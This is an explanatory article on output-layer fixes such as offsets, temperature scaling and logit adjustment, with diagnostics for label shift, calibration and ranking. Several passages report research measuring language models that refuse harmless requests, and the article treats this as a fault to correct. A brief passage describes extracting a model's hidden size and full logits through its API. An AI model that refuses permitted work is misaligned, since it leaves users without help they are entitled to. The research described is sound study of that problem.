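# When Output-Layer Corrections Fix a Model's Behavior: Lessons from Label Shift and Calibration Research

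## What an output-layer fix is

An output-layer fix changes the scores that a trained model gives its possible outputs and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace one version of the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used a single scaling factor to test whether a set of probability forecasts varied too much or too little. Interest revived when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the accurate networks of the day were badly overconfident, and that fitting one number after training corrected much of that overconfidence.

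Output-layer fixes take little compute and are easy to remove, which makes them appealing for language models too, for faults such as refusing harmless requests. Whether they can work depends on where the error comes from.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its network turns the input into internal activations (the model's representation of the input) and computes from them one number per class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

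$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy case with four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax gives 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four would leave every probability unchanged. The difference between two logits is the log-odds of the two classes, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit for "the", which makes "all" $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as probable. With only two classes, the log-odds determine both probabilities. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, +2.2 means about 90%, and −2.2 means about 10%.

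A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. It computes a logit for every token, and a decoding rule either picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the input and the network runs again, so each choice affects all the later logits. A small correction at one token can change a whole paragraph, or its effect can fade after a word or two.

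### A moderation classifier in the wrong place

Suppose a company trains a classifier to flag harmful messages, using data that is half harmful, and then runs it on a platform where 2% of messages are harmful. This kind of mismatch is common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes classifiers for 97 Reddit communities, each trained on equal numbers of moderated and unmoderated comments so that the model would learn the features of the two classes and not just their frequencies. *SLM-Mod* (2024) cites an estimate of around 5% for antisocial behavior in 97 popular Reddit communities. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, report that Facebook's own figure for hate speech was 2 posts in 1,000.

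The class prior is how common each class is before anyone looks at the message. Harmful messages make up 50% of the training data but 2% of the messages in use. The likelihood is how common a message, or one of its features, is within each class. The posterior is the probability of each class given the message, and it depends on both the prior and the likelihood.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 45% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them harmful, 2,250 harmful and 250 harmless messages contain the phrase, so the posterior probability that a message containing it is harmful is 90%. Among 10,000 messages on the platform, only 200 are harmful. The phrase appears in 90 of those and in 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so the posterior is now 90 out of 580, or 15.5%. The phrase is still nine times as common in harmful messages, so it is as strong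 a piece of evidence as before. But a classifier that learned the 90% posterior will still output 90%, and will flag 490 harmless messages to catch 90 harmful ones.

The new prior multiplies every message's odds of being harmful by the same factor, so subtracting one fixed number from the "harmful" logit corrects all the posteriors.

### When the data change in other ways

That convenience depends on label shift, the assumption that harmful and harmless messages on the platform each look just like those in training, and only their proportions differ. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same detector flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift holds by construction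 if the moderation team balanced its data by randomly discarding harmless messages from this same platform, but it may not hold if the data came from somewhere else.

Under covariate shift, the mix of messages changes, but the correct label for each message does not. Suppose the platform attracts many gamers, who tell each other "I'll destroy you tonight". Such messages were always harmless between players, but the training data contained very few of them. Wu and Resnick (2024) give a real example in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. Researchers have applied Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from forums such as Wikipedia's and the New York Times's, to Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

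They also point out that two quite different kinds of message can get the same score, say 70%. If one kind becomes more common, the share of harmful messages among those scored 70% changes, even though the right answer for each message stays the same. Someone who sees only the scores can't detect this change.

Finally, the meaning of "harmful" can change. If the company rewrites its policy to cover medical misinformation, a message that used to be acceptable can become a violation. This is concept shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight. The pictures don't change, so nothing in them would reveal the shift, and somebody has to supply new labels.

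Real platforms combine all of these. *DriftGuard* (2026) bases its moderation framework on the observation that coded abuse, or abuse of one identity group, can grow while the overall distribution of text barely moves. Coded language changes how harmful messages look, so it breaks the label-shift assumption even if the 2% figure is still correct.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the answers it gives 80%, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from that. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

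$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions. It gives five answers at 80% confidence, and all five are right. It gives the other five at 60% confidence, and two are right. The model is underconfident by 0.2 on the first group and overconfident by 0.2 on the second, so ECE is 0.2 when each group has its own bin. If all ten predictions share one bin, ECE drops to zero, because average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. This is an extreme case of the binning bias that Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, lists among ECE's weaknesses.

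ECE also doesn't measure ranking. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The ten predictions have an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The two measures can differ widely. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. After exclusions, 87 conjectures remained.

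| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The model solved nine, about 10%, against an average forecast of 62%. ECE was 0.513, which is dreadful. AUROC was 0.714, which is respectable: the higher forecasts did tend to go to the problems it solved. (With nine successes, some of them on closely related problems, the second figure is rough.)

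The gap between a language model's confidence and its accuracy varies with the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found average confidence of 88% against 79% accuracy, but the models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence came within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. For the same model family, the gap was 51 points on the mathematical conjectures, so a correction fitted on portraits would not have helped there.

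### Offsets, temperatures and learned functions

The simplest output-layer fix is a constant offset, a number added to the logit of one class or token regardless of the input. In the four-word example, adding 0.5 to the logit of "the" raises its probability from 33% to 45% and lowers that of "all" from 44% to 37%, so "the" becomes the top choice. The odds between "your" and "that" stay the same because neither logit changed.

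A temperature is a positive number that divides all the logits. At temperature 0.5 the four words get 59%, 32%, 7% and 2%; at temperature 10 they get 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%. The order of the words never changes, so a model that always takes the most probable token produces the same text at any temperature. People who generate text usually set the temperature by hand, while people who want calibrated probabilities fit it to labelled examples.

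The conjecture forecasts show why the choice between a temperature and an offset matters. For a yes-or-no forecast, raising the temperature shrinks the log-odds towards zero, which moves the forecast towards 50%. No temperature can lower a forecast of 62% to 10%, but adding an offset of about −2.6 to the log-odds can.

A learned function of the scores is more flexible. With two classes, Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, which combines a temperature with an offset. Matrix scaling extends this to many classes by making each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset. It needs 20 fitted numbers for four words and about ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It can also change the model's top choices, which may raise or lower accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes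 them. Some methods are nonlinear, including ones in which a small neural network sets the temperature. But any function that uses only the scores must give the same result for two inputs with the same scores.

Retraining has no such limit, because it can alter every layer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses retraining to reduce needless refusals. On harmless prompts, its training reward averages one model's helpfulness rating with another model's classification of whether the response was a refusal. Activation steering falls between retraining and an output-layer fix, because it changes the internal activations while the model runs but leaves the weights alone. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports tests of steering on models that take audio input, and measures whether it lowers the refusal rate for harmless requests without lowering the rate for harmful ones.

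### Behavior that people try to fix at the output

Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Jurafsky and Martin also use the word for a stage of training in which the model learns to produce responses that people preferred. Alignment failures that people might try to fix at the output layer include overconfidence, favoring one answer option (such as choosing "A" in a multiple-choice test more often than "A" is right), and agreeing with the user regardless of what they say.

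Needless refusal is the most thoroughly measured of these. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused to help plan a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech.

The audit gives some reason to doubt that an offset against refusing would fix a model that refuses too many harmless prompts. The offset would raise the model's threshold for refusal, but the threshold may not be the only problem. If models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless prompts would comply with fewer harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the correlation was practically zero (−0.03). Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones, while the rates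 for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.80% and 0.16%. Moving Airavata's threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so it is unlikely to bring both rates down to Qwen's.

An output-layer fix can correct these behaviors only if the error lies in the output scores alone. This is true of the moderation classifier under pure label shift, where a single-number correction is enough. But if a coded insult gets the same score as small talk, no function of the score can separate them. With a language model, it is often hard to tell from the outputs which kind of error is present. A model that picks "A" too often may have a fixed bias towards that letter, or it may have no information about which option is right.

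## Finding out whether an output correction can fix the error

Two models can make identical decisions and still need different fixes. Suppose two language models each refuse all eight requests in a test, four harmful and four harmless, so both score four out of eight. The table gives their refusal log-odds (refusing versus complying), which are positive when the model refuses.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
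|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 4.5 |
| Model B | 5, 3, 7, 2 | 6, 4, 8, 1 |

Subtracting 4.75 from Model A's log-odds makes all eight decisions right, with the lowest harmful request at +0.25 and the highest harmless one at −0.25. No offset makes every decision right for Model B. Subtracting 1.5 makes it comply with the harmless request whose log-odds were 1, which brings the number of right decisions to five, the most any offset can achieve.

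AUROC distinguishes the two models before anyone fits a correction. Model A gives the harmful request the higher log-odds in all 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so its AUROC is 1. Model B does so in 7 of the 16 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

### What a correction leaves unchanged

A temperature never changes which class scores highest for an input, because $T$ is positive and so $z_i > z_j$ implies $z_i/T > z_j/T$. With two classes, the log-odds keep their sign, so Model A would refuse all eight requests at any temperature.

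The log-odds between two classes on input $x$ are $\ell(x)$. Adding a constant offset $b$ moves the decision threshold from 0 to $-b$, because $\ell(x) + b > 0$ exactly when $\ell(x) > -b$. The inputs stay in the same order, because $\ell(x_1) + b > \ell(x_2) + b$ exactly when $\ell(x_1) > \ell(x_2)$. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same.

No function of the outputs can separate inputs that receive the same output. If $s(x_1) = s(x_2)$, then $g(s(x_1)) = g(s(x_2))$ for every function $g$. Randomizing the correction doesn't help, because both inputs then have the same probability of each result. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) draws on a more general theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. A model goes from a hidden state to log-odds and then to a yes or no, and each step can lose information about the right answer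 but can't add any.

Model B's eight log-odds are all different, so a flexible enough function could separate the harmful requests from the others. The harmful requests have log-odds of 2, 3, 5 and 7. A rule that refuses at exactly those values gets all eight requests right, but there is no reason to expect it to work on a new request.

The results about temperature and offsets also have limits. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs gets the more confident answer. For example, logits of 1, 0 and −10 give the top class 73%, and logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 give it 69%, but at temperature 0.5 the order reverses, with 88% for the first input and 91% for the second. The proofs also assume fixed logits, but a model that samples text at a new temperature may write different words, which would change its later logits. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli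 (2026) found that raising a language model's temperature shifted its threshold and also increased its AUROC.

### A procedure for the diagnosis

The first step is to collect labeled cases from the traffic the model will face, including plenty of harmless requests that look alarming. Eight cases are far too few. Even if the log-odds carried no information, an AUROC measured on four harmful and four harmless requests would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22. With 100 of each, the standard deviation is 0.04. Some of the cases need to be held out to test the correction.

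Log-odds are better to record than rounded probabilities because they preserve differences between confidence values near 100%. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another. Confidence computed from the logits was often near 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Probabilities of 99.99% and 99.9999% look the same on a plot, but their log-odds are 9.2 and 13.8, and that difference may still help to rank the cases.

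The next step is to measure AUROC, both overall and for each important kind of case. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested answered yes too often, but the problem was more than a simple offset. They wrongly answered yes for 40% of indirect causes and 36% of reversed ones, compared with 28% of other pairs without a direct link. Raising the threshold for a yes would remove some of these errors, but it wouldn't make the models any better at telling a direct cause from an indirect one.

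The next step is to center the log-odds by subtracting the number that makes the share of refusals match the known share of harmful requests. If half the requests are harmful, that number is the median. Model A's median is 4.75, the same offset that fixed it above. Model B's median is 4.5, and subtracting it gets four of eight cases right. If only 10% of requests are harmful, the number to subtract is the 90th percentile. Centering requires only the overall share of harmful requests, but checking whether it helped requires the labeled cases.

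Finally, plot confidence against accuracy. Treat the refusal log-odds as a forecast that the request is harmful, and bin the cases by forecast, as for ECE. A fitted line summarizes the plot:

$$\text{log-odds that } x \text{ is harmful} = a + b\,\ell(x)$$

For a calibrated model, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. A nonzero $a$ points to an offset. The slope $b$ is the scaling factor from David Cox's 1958 test and equals one divided by the temperature. The forecasts vary too little if $b$ is above 1 and too much if it is between 0 and 1.

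This last step can fail on a small sample. Once the offset has made all of Model A's decisions correct, the best-fitting slope is infinite. Mattei and Loureiro prove the equivalent result for temperature, showing that fitting on data with no errors drives the temperature to zero, which makes the model completely certain of every prediction.

The results then point to one of three kinds of error, though a real model can have more than one.

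| Error | AUROC | Effect of centering | Confidence against accuracy | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | High | Large gain in accuracy | Forecasts too high throughout, or too low throughout | A constant offset |
| Scale | High | Little gain | Forecasts too extreme at both ends, or too timid | A temperature |
| Ordering | Near 0.5 or below | Little gain | Higher forecasts don't go with more harmful requests | Information beyond the log-odds, or retraining |

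Medical statisticians face the same choice when a risk model stops fitting new patients. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* sets out a series of statistical tests for choosing among four options: leave the model alone, re-estimate its intercept (an offset), re-estimate its intercept and slope (an offset and a temperature), or refit it entirely. Refitting can correct the ordering, but in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, it never outperformed the simpler recalibrations and often needed substantially more data to match them. That is a good reason to try an offset first when AUROC is already high. The simple corrections work less well when the predictors have different effects in the new population, according to the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or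 validated using clustered data*.

### Offset and ordering errors in real models

Villuri and colleagues found a real counterpart to Model A. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, which it did in half the cases. The model answered YES every time because its YES-versus-NO log-odds averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. But the log-odds still distinguished conclusions that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.887.

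The corpus contained 30 logical structures. Fitting one offset on 29 of them and testing it on the one left out, repeated for each structure, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median worked equally well. The larger Qwen3-4B's threshold was already about right, and the same correction did not improve its accuracy.

Changing the answer labels caused an ordering error. When the correct answer was "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for any other, the 4B model's AUROC fell to 0.03 under one order of the options. The model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, and adding an offset to its log-odds left accuracy at about 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.97, but one would need to know that this particular prompt reversed the ranking.

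Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a reason to be wary of such a reversal. Six open-weight models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI, both before and after post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant). Post-trained Gemma 3 12B ranked short chat messages the wrong way round (AUROC about 0.28) but textbook summaries the right way round (about 0.68). Flipping the sign would therefore improve the ranking of the chats but worsen that of the summaries. A general bias towards "human" can't explain a backward ranking, because it would shift all the texts alike. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies separated the human and AI texts well, so the texts were distinguishable.

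A poor AUROC can mean that the model lacks the right information or that it has the information but doesn't use it. Villuri and colleagues check which with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In one of their tasks, an ant makes several moves on a grid and the model has to verify its final position. With four to six moves, the small model's log-odds had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe reached only 0.58, so there was little to recover. With two or three moves, the log-odds had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe reached 0.70, so the model's activations contained some information about the ant's position that wasn't reflected in its answer.

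### When only the decisions are visible

Some services return text without any logits. Refusal rates can then stand in for the log-odds, with the help of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

For refusals, $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. The criterion, $c$, measures its bias against refusing. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. A model that refuses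 97.7% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones also has a $d'$ of 2, but its $c$ is −1. The second model refuses more requests of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured criterion and sensitivity in 13 models under many different system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. More explicit prompts lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed sensitivity, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. Sensitivity varied far more between models than between prompts. Rewriting a system prompt therefore seems to act mostly like an offset, and it is unlikely to fix a model that ranks requests badly.

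These figures are approximate. Another language model classified the responses as refusals or other kinds of reply, and a human rater agreed with 72 of the 105 labels checked. The formulas also assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests have the same spread. When the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change $d'$ a little, and Cacioli found unequal spreads in every model tested on telling right answers from wrong ones.

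### What a language model's full logits reveal

So far, the output has been a single number, the log-odds between two options. But a language model's logits for its whole vocabulary carry far more information. To compute them, the model multiplies its final hidden state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ that has one row per token:

$$z = Wh$$

The logits can therefore vary in only $d$ independent directions, however large the vocabulary. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate the hidden width $d$ of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from its outputs alone. They estimated a width of about 4,096, for a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

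A two-class classifier of that width squeezes 4,096 numbers into one log-odds value and discards the rest. The language model instead provides 100,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. As long as the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, which is the usual case, anyone who has $W$ can solve for the hidden state:

$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top z$$

Two hidden states can give the same probabilities over two tokens but different probabilities once a third token is added. For example, the hidden states could be (2, −1) and (5, 2), with two tokens whose logits are the first and second numbers. The log-odds between the tokens are 3 for both states, so no function of the log-odds can distinguish the states. If a third token's logit is the sum of the two numbers, the logits are 2, −1 and 1 for the first state and 5, 2 and 7 for the second. The most probable token is then the first token for the first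 state and the third token for the second.

No function can separate inputs with identical outputs, but two inputs will hardly ever have identical logits for all 100,000 tokens. Any function of the final hidden state is also a function of the full logits, so a function learned from the full logits is in effect a probe on the final layer. It can use distinctions that are missing from the refusal log-odds and put requests in a new order, so it might fix Model B, which no offset can. But even a linear version has one weight per token, of which about 4,096 are independent, so it needs many more labeled cases than an offset does. With too few, it will learn meaningless rules.

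It also works only at the current position. The model chooses the next token from the final hidden state at that position, and information that stayed in an earlier layer, or at an earlier word of the prompt, may never have reached that state.

Limited access can be another obstacle, since many services return only the few most probable tokens. Finlayson and colleagues consider a service that returns the top five and lets users add offsets to chosen tokens. They estimate that reconstructing a full set of probabilities takes about 25,000 calls. Once a user has collected enough full sets to map the directions in which the logits can vary, each additional set takes about 800 calls.

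### How far a later correction can fall short

Even a correction that helps may leave a model far worse than one trained for the purpose from the start. Fairness research has studied this gap. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a way to correct a trained predictor, such as a credit score, so that it satisfies equalized odds. For loans, this means that approval rates are equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default.

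Their correction looks only at a person's score and group. It gives each group its own threshold, which amounts to an offset that depends on the group, and where necessary it picks at random between two thresholds. They prove that this is the best possible solution if the score is the true probability of repayment given everything known about the applicant. Once that probability is known, the applicant's other details add nothing about whether they will repay. If the score is only close to the true probability, the extra loss is at most

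$$2\sqrt{2}\; d_K$$

for a loss between 0 and 1. Here $d_K$ is the largest gap between the distributions of the actual and the ideal score, within any combination of group and outcome.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly the method can do when that condition fails. In one version of their example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership, coded 0 or 1, matches the outcome 90% of the time, and a second feature matches it 80% of the time, independently of group once the outcome is known. A classifier trained only to make as few mistakes as possible follows the group and ignores the feature:

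| Group | Feature | True probability of repaying | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 69% | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 31% | Reject |
| 0 | 0 | 3% | Reject |

The decision gives no information beyond the group. A correction that uses only the decision and the group can therefore satisfy equalized odds only by making the same decision for everyone or by tossing a coin, and either is wrong half the time. A classifier that used the feature alone would also satisfy equalized odds, but would be wrong only 20% of the time.

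A correction applied to the true probabilities would have reached that 20%. With a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0, the corrected decision matches the feature exactly. The correction failed because it was applied to yes-or-no predictions, which had already lost the information it needed.

Keeping the probabilities isn't always enough. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a model that predicts a number instead of a decision and can use only one input. Training again selects the group as that input, and correcting the model afterwards again gives everyone the same prediction. They conclude that training has to take fairness into account.

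In practice, the gap can be much smaller. Cruz and Hardt, in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), compared more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six datasets. In every case, they could reach any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates by correcting the most accurate model. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result on one income dataset, where decision rules applied to an ordinary logistic regression clearly beat a method that builds fairness into training.

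Those results are encouraging for predictors trained directly on the outcome of interest, whose scores can come close to the true probability. But language models generally aren't trained to make their refusal log-odds match the probability that a request is harmful, so the optimality guarantee doesn't apply to them. A high AUROC on labeled requests is better evidence that an offset will work.

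## Correcting for a known change in class frequencies

When a classifier ranks inputs well and only the class frequencies have changed, Bayes' rule gives the exact offset in terms of the old and new frequencies, so it doesn't have to be fitted to labeled examples.

### Deriving the offset

Write $p(k)$ for the prior of class $k$ in the training data and $q(k)$ for its prior in use. Under training conditions, Bayes' rule gives the likelihood of input $x$ within class $k$:

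$$p(x \mid k) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(k)}$$

The same rule holds in use, with $q$ in place of $p$. Label shift means that $p(x \mid k) = q(x \mid k)$. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

$$q(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \frac{q(k)}{p(k)} \cdot p(k \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same for every class, so it is simply the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The correction therefore multiplies each class probability by the new prior over the old prior and renormalizes:

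$$q(k \mid x) = \frac{\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}\,p(k \mid x)}{\sum_j \frac{q(j)}{p(j)}\,p(j \mid x)}$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so multiplying a probability by a ratio amounts to adding the ratio's logarithm to the logit:

$$z'_k = z_k + \log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

In the moderation example, a score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. Moving from 50% harmful messages to 2% changes the prior odds from 1 to 2/98, or 0.0204. The new odds are 9 × 0.0204 = 0.184, which is a probability of 0.155, matching the earlier message counts. The correction adds −3.22 to the harmful logit and +0.67 to the harmless logit, so the log-odds fall by 3.89. A message is now more likely harmful than not only if its original score is above 0.98.

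The derivation relies on label shift in one step, which sets the two likelihoods equal. If harmful messages on the platform differ from those in training, the offset may be the wrong size for some or all messages.

Using a model's output in place of $p(k \mid x)$ also assumes that the output matches the true probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class formula and noted that it applies to true probabilities. Suppose the moderation classifier outputs 90% for messages of which only 80% were harmful in training. Their true odds of being harmful were 4 to 1, not 9 to 1, so the corrected probability should be 7.5%, but the formula gives 15.5%. The correction leaves the odds 2.25 times too high, as they were before.

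*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) identifies calibration on the training distribution as necessary for an unbiased correction. This calibration is also enough to make the corrected scores calibrated. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, as does the distribution of messages, so the derivation also works with the score in place of $x$. An overconfident classifier therefore needs to be calibrated on data like the training data before the offset is added.

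Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested the formula on three medical datasets in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases of each class, then tested them on data where one class made up 20% of cases. Given the true new frequencies, the correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. The gains for diabetes and liver disorders are less impressive than they look, because always predicting the more common class would have scored 80%.

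The correction did better on an artificial problem with 1,000 training cases. When one class fell from 50% to 10% of cases, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, while always predicting the more common class would give 90%. All these tests used known frequencies; unknown frequencies have to be estimated from unlabeled data. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covers 30 medical classification tasks and reports that ignoring a change in disease frequency can severely damage calibration, decision thresholds and performance estimates.

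### Logit adjustment for rare classes

A constant answer can have high accuracy because accuracy gives little weight to rare classes. The balanced error avoids this by computing the error rate within each of the $L$ classes and averaging the rates:

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{class } k)$$

A constant answer gets one class entirely right and all the others entirely wrong, so with two classes its balanced error is 50%.

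Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, revisited an older correction for this objective. Choosing class $k$ for input $x$ adds $p(x \mid k)/L$ to the balanced accuracy, so the best choice for every input is the class with the largest $p(x \mid k)$. By Bayes' rule, that is the class with the largest $p(k \mid x)/p(k)$, or in logits the largest

$$z_k - \log p(k)$$

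This is the same correction as before with equal new priors for all classes.

Whether to aim for a low balanced error depends on the task. Suppose the moderation company had trained its classifier on the platform's own traffic, so that the phrase in the earlier example correctly scored 15.5%. Subtracting the log frequencies would push the score back up to 90%, and the company would again flag 490 harmless messages to catch 90 harmful ones. With 200 harmful messages and 9,800 harmless ones, the balanced error counts each missed harmful message as heavily as 49 false alarms. Balanced error makes more sense for a task like identifying species in photographs, where a rare species may matter as much as a common one.

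Menon and colleagues added a strength parameter, $\tau$, and chose the class with the largest $z_k - \tau \log p(k)$. Dividing this expression by $\tau$ doesn't change which class scores highest, so a strength of 2 picks the same class as dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 and then subtracting the full log frequency. The strength therefore compensates for logits that are too large or too small.

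They also described a training version, which adds $\tau \log p(k)$ to each logit in the loss but not when the model makes predictions. The sum of the logit and this offset fits the imbalanced data, so the logit alone comes to represent the balanced probabilities. Using both versions would correct for the same imbalance twice.

Their tests used image datasets with very uneven class sizes. In the two CIFAR datasets, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The table gives balanced error in percent. The tuned row uses the best strength for each dataset, so it shows the best result tuning could have achieved.

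| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Offset after training, strength 1 | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Offset after training, tuned | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
| Offset during training, strength 1 | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

For these networks, which were standard at the time, applying the offset at strength 1 after training gave most of the benefit of applying it during training on every dataset, from 61% on CIFAR-100 to 94% on CIFAR-10. An earlier method instead rescaled each class's weights, which multiplies the logit by a positive number and so can't raise a rare class with a negative logit above a class with a positive one. In a simulated problem with 5% positive cases, the offset came close to the lowest possible balanced error, while rescaling only increased the error.

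An offset still can't improve a poor ranking. *Where Mixture Recognition Fails* (2026) tests models that identify the two ingredients of a mixture from recordings of its smell. Subtracting the log-odds of each ingredient's training frequency raised accuracy for the second-ranked ingredient by 2.3 to 13.9 points. But accuracy for the first-ranked ingredient fell by more, so every model's top two contained more wrong ingredients. The correction raised the scores of rare ingredients relative to common ones without making the models any better at recognizing either.

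### When counted frequencies give the wrong offset

The formula calls for the prior reflected in the model's outputs, and counting the training labels may not give it. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, instead estimate an effective prior by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the $n$ training inputs:

$$\hat p(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{\text{model}}(k \mid x_i)$$

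Suppose half of the moderation classifier's training data were harmful, but its average score on those data was 60%. Its effective prior odds are then 1.5. Correcting for a harmful rate of 2% multiplies the odds by 0.0204/1.5 = 0.0136, so a score of 90% becomes 10.9%. Using the training data's actual prior odds of 1 would give 15.5%.

In one network that Bhat and colleagues examined, the bias towards the most common classes was stronger than expected from the label counts. They compared the two offsets on balanced test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, and imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

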